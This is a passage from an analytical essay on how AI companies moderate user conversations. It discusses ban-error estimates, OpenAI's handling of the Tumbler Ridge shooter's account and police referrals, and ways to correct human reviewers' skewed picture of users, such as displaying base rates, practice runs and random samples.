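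The rise from 2.9% to 10.6% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned people for reasons that were easier to disprove.

A company could learn more by drawing 1,000 at random from all its bans, including those nobody appealed, and having staff judge them again. The staff should also see some accounts that were not banned, without knowing which are which, so they can't assume every account deserved a ban. If 3.7% of the bans were wrong and the staff judged correctly, they would find about 37 wrong bans, and their estimate of the error rate would usually fall between 2.5% and 4.9%.

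### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. Software had detected the account and staff had reviewed it, but the company didn't tell the police.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do about messages that described gun violence over several days. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided against it. OpenAI's rule required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and the company said it also considers privacy and the distress that needless police contact can cause.

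O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had since made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can refer the account. OpenAI would have referred this account under the new rule. DW reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police.

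British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, making claims that no court had yet tested. The province relies partly on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist's duty to warn, which no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Outsiders can't easily judge what the reviewers should have concluded, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

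The case shows that staff who mostly see flagged material can still dismiss a real danger, but not that they usually underestimate danger, since people know about this account only because of what its owner later did. To judge the old rule, one would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what became of their owners.

Suppose that OpenAI bans 10,000 accounts a year for similar messages, and one of the owners later attacks people, so each account has a 0.01% chance of belonging to a future attacker. Suppose also that a report to the police has a 10% chance of preventing an attack. Reporting all 10,000 would then be worthwhile if an attack is at least about 100,000 times as bad as a needless police visit. Two managers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to report, because they disagree about how much worse an attack is than a needless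 visit.

The chance that a report will prevent harm matters too. In this case, the local police already knew the shooter from several home visits over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns, so it is unclear what a report from OpenAI would have changed. If companies reported thousands of harmless people, officers might have less time for each case.

A referral can seriously harm the person reported. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise it led to the jailing of an innocent man.

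Companies can also respond in milder ways. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat does much less harm than an arrest, so it can require less evidence. But the rule applies to every user, including crime novelists, so OpenAI should judge it by how common real threats are among all conversations.

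### Showing reviewers the right numbers

No published trial appears to have tested whether changing how moderators work corrects their beliefs about users. Most of the evidence for the remedies below comes from volunteers doing other tasks, and some remedies have little direct evidence.

The cheapest remedy is probably to display the relevant rates beside the queue. In the two-filter example, a reviewer could see:

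- 59% of conversations in this queue are violations;
- 0.1% of all conversations are violations;
- 0.025% of users committed a violation in this period.

The first figure is for deciding cases, and the others are for thinking about rules and users. A company that showed reviewers only the 0.1% figure could do harm, because they might use it to judge flagged conversations.

This might help, because a simple hint reduced selection neglect in Enke's experiment, and students who knew the share of blast cells adjusted their criterion. It may not make reviewers think better of people, since Lee and colleagues' correction left cynicism and trust unchanged. The company would have to pay for random samples to keep the figures accurate.

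Internal and public reports should give the same kind of context. "We confirmed 720 violations" would become "We confirmed 720 violations among a million conversations by 200,000 users, and we estimate from a random check that there were about 1,000 in total." Adding this takes little extra work once the sample exists, though a company may not want competitors to know how many users it has. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing any particular measure.

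### Context and hidden flags

The Reddit data on accounts with extreme comments suggest that an account's history, which OpenAI's reviewers can already see, can help with individual cases. But reviewers need to know how active the account is as well as how often a filter has flagged it. With a 1% false positive rate, someone with 300 harmless conversations will have three false flags on average. Three flags are weak evidence against that person, but much stronger evidence against someone who has had only three conversations.

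Repeated flags can also come from the same mistake. If a filter misreads a Dungeons & Dragons player's questions about combat, ten flags may be barely stronger evidence than one. Reviewers should look for a different kind of evidence before treating a long record as proof.

An account's history can be incomplete, too. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the shooter's name. In the Brazilian case, the defence lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. More context could help in both kinds of case, but it takes longer to read and exposes more of a person's private life.

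Hiding the flag is meant to stop reviewers from counting it twice. Reviewers would read the conversation and record a judgement before seeing which filter had flagged it and why. They would still know that something had flagged it, unless the queue also contained ordinary conversations. Hiding the flag would also slow them down when the problem is one sentence in a very long chat. Park and colleagues hid the flags from the people who labelled Reddit comments but didn't test whether this changed the labels. The method appears to be untested on moderators.

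### Feedback and practice runs

The experiments with dots and shapes suggest that telling reviewers immediately whether they were right can make them miss more violations when violations are rare. A company could still use quick feedback to teach reviewers a new policy, but it should count both misses and false alarms. It also needs correct answers for borderline cases, where experienced staff may disagree.

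Researchers have also tried misleading feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were told that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, and then found more of the rare targets. A company that did this would be lying to its staff about their work. Exaggerating misses can also make people too ready to see a target, as the mammography experiment showed.

Short practice runs are a more honest option. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in a 2007 study in which people searched bags for guns and knives. In the middle of a long series in which weapons were rare, people did a short run in which half of the bags contained one, with feedback after each answer. They missed fewer weapons as a result.

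Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea again with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The students saw 250 ordinary displays without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. Some students also did a practice run of 50 displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Others had 50 extra displays scattered through the series, all with a T. The extra displays came with feedback, and both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%.

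Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted a fake one. A moderation team could put known violations into the queue in the same way, which would also let managers see when a tired reviewer's performance was getting worse.

But the students improved mainly at finding the kind of target they had practised. When they had to look for both Ts and Os, the improvement for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Practice with obvious threats may therefore do little to help moderators catch subtle fraud. Moderators would also see more disturbing material, and at the students' ratio they would judge one test item for every five real ones.

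A further experiment by Becker and colleagues suggested that the extra displays work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit. The method could therefore reduce misses by strengthening reviewers' belief that violations are common, which is a more basic problem if the aim is to correct their picture of users. Nobody appears to have tested whether moderators could benefit from practice runs while also knowing the true rate.

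Becker and colleagues list several other ways of reducing misses that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search the same image helped in one study but not in another. These were image searches, so the methods might work differently with conversations, but a company shouldn't assume that more time or a second reviewer will solve the problem.

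### Mixing in ordinary conversations

Adding random conversations to the queue would let reviewers see ordinary use. It would also make violations rarer in the queue, which could lead reviewers to miss more of them. In Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment on rare targets, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

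A moderate mixture wouldn't make violations nearly that rare. If half of a reviewer's 500 daily items came from the final queue and half were random, about 30% would be violations. The larger drawback might be the time spent on random items, because the reviewer would judge 250 flagged conversations a day instead of 500.

A smaller number, such as 20 random conversations a day, might be enough. Violations would still make up about 57% of the reviewer's items, so the reviewer probably wouldn't miss many more of them. Over 230 working days, the reviewer would read 4,600 random conversations and find about five violations. We don't know whether this would correct the reviewer's beliefs, since the worst flagged cases might still be the easiest to remember.

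The company could show these conversations separately and tell reviewers that they are random, which would leave the flagged queue unchanged. But reviewers might then read the random conversations less carefully, so the company should check their judgements before using them to measure prevalence.

Rotation is another way to show reviewers ordinary use. A reviewer could spend one week in ten labelling the random sample that the company needs anyway. Moving between two flagged queues would be less useful, since it would only replace one selected sample with another. A specialist in extremist slang may be hard to replace for a week. Habits from one queue can also carry over to the next, though a short warm-up on items with known answers might help. Nobody appears to have tested rotation as a way to correct moderators' beliefs.

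Both methods are easier on a public platform than with an AI assistant. If 100 reviewers each read 20 different random conversations a day, they would read 460,000 private conversations a year, and all but about 460 would be harmless. The company could instead give all 100 reviewers the same 4,600 conversations, which would affect far fewer users, but 100 people would read each conversation.

It could also use only conversations that people have agreed to share, or summaries from a tool such as Clio. But people who agree to share may not be typical, and a summary may leave out the small details that show what ordinary use is like. For an assistant, it therefore seems sensible to start with displayed rates and a small set of shared conversations, and to have staff read more private chats only if a trial shows that this improves their decisions.
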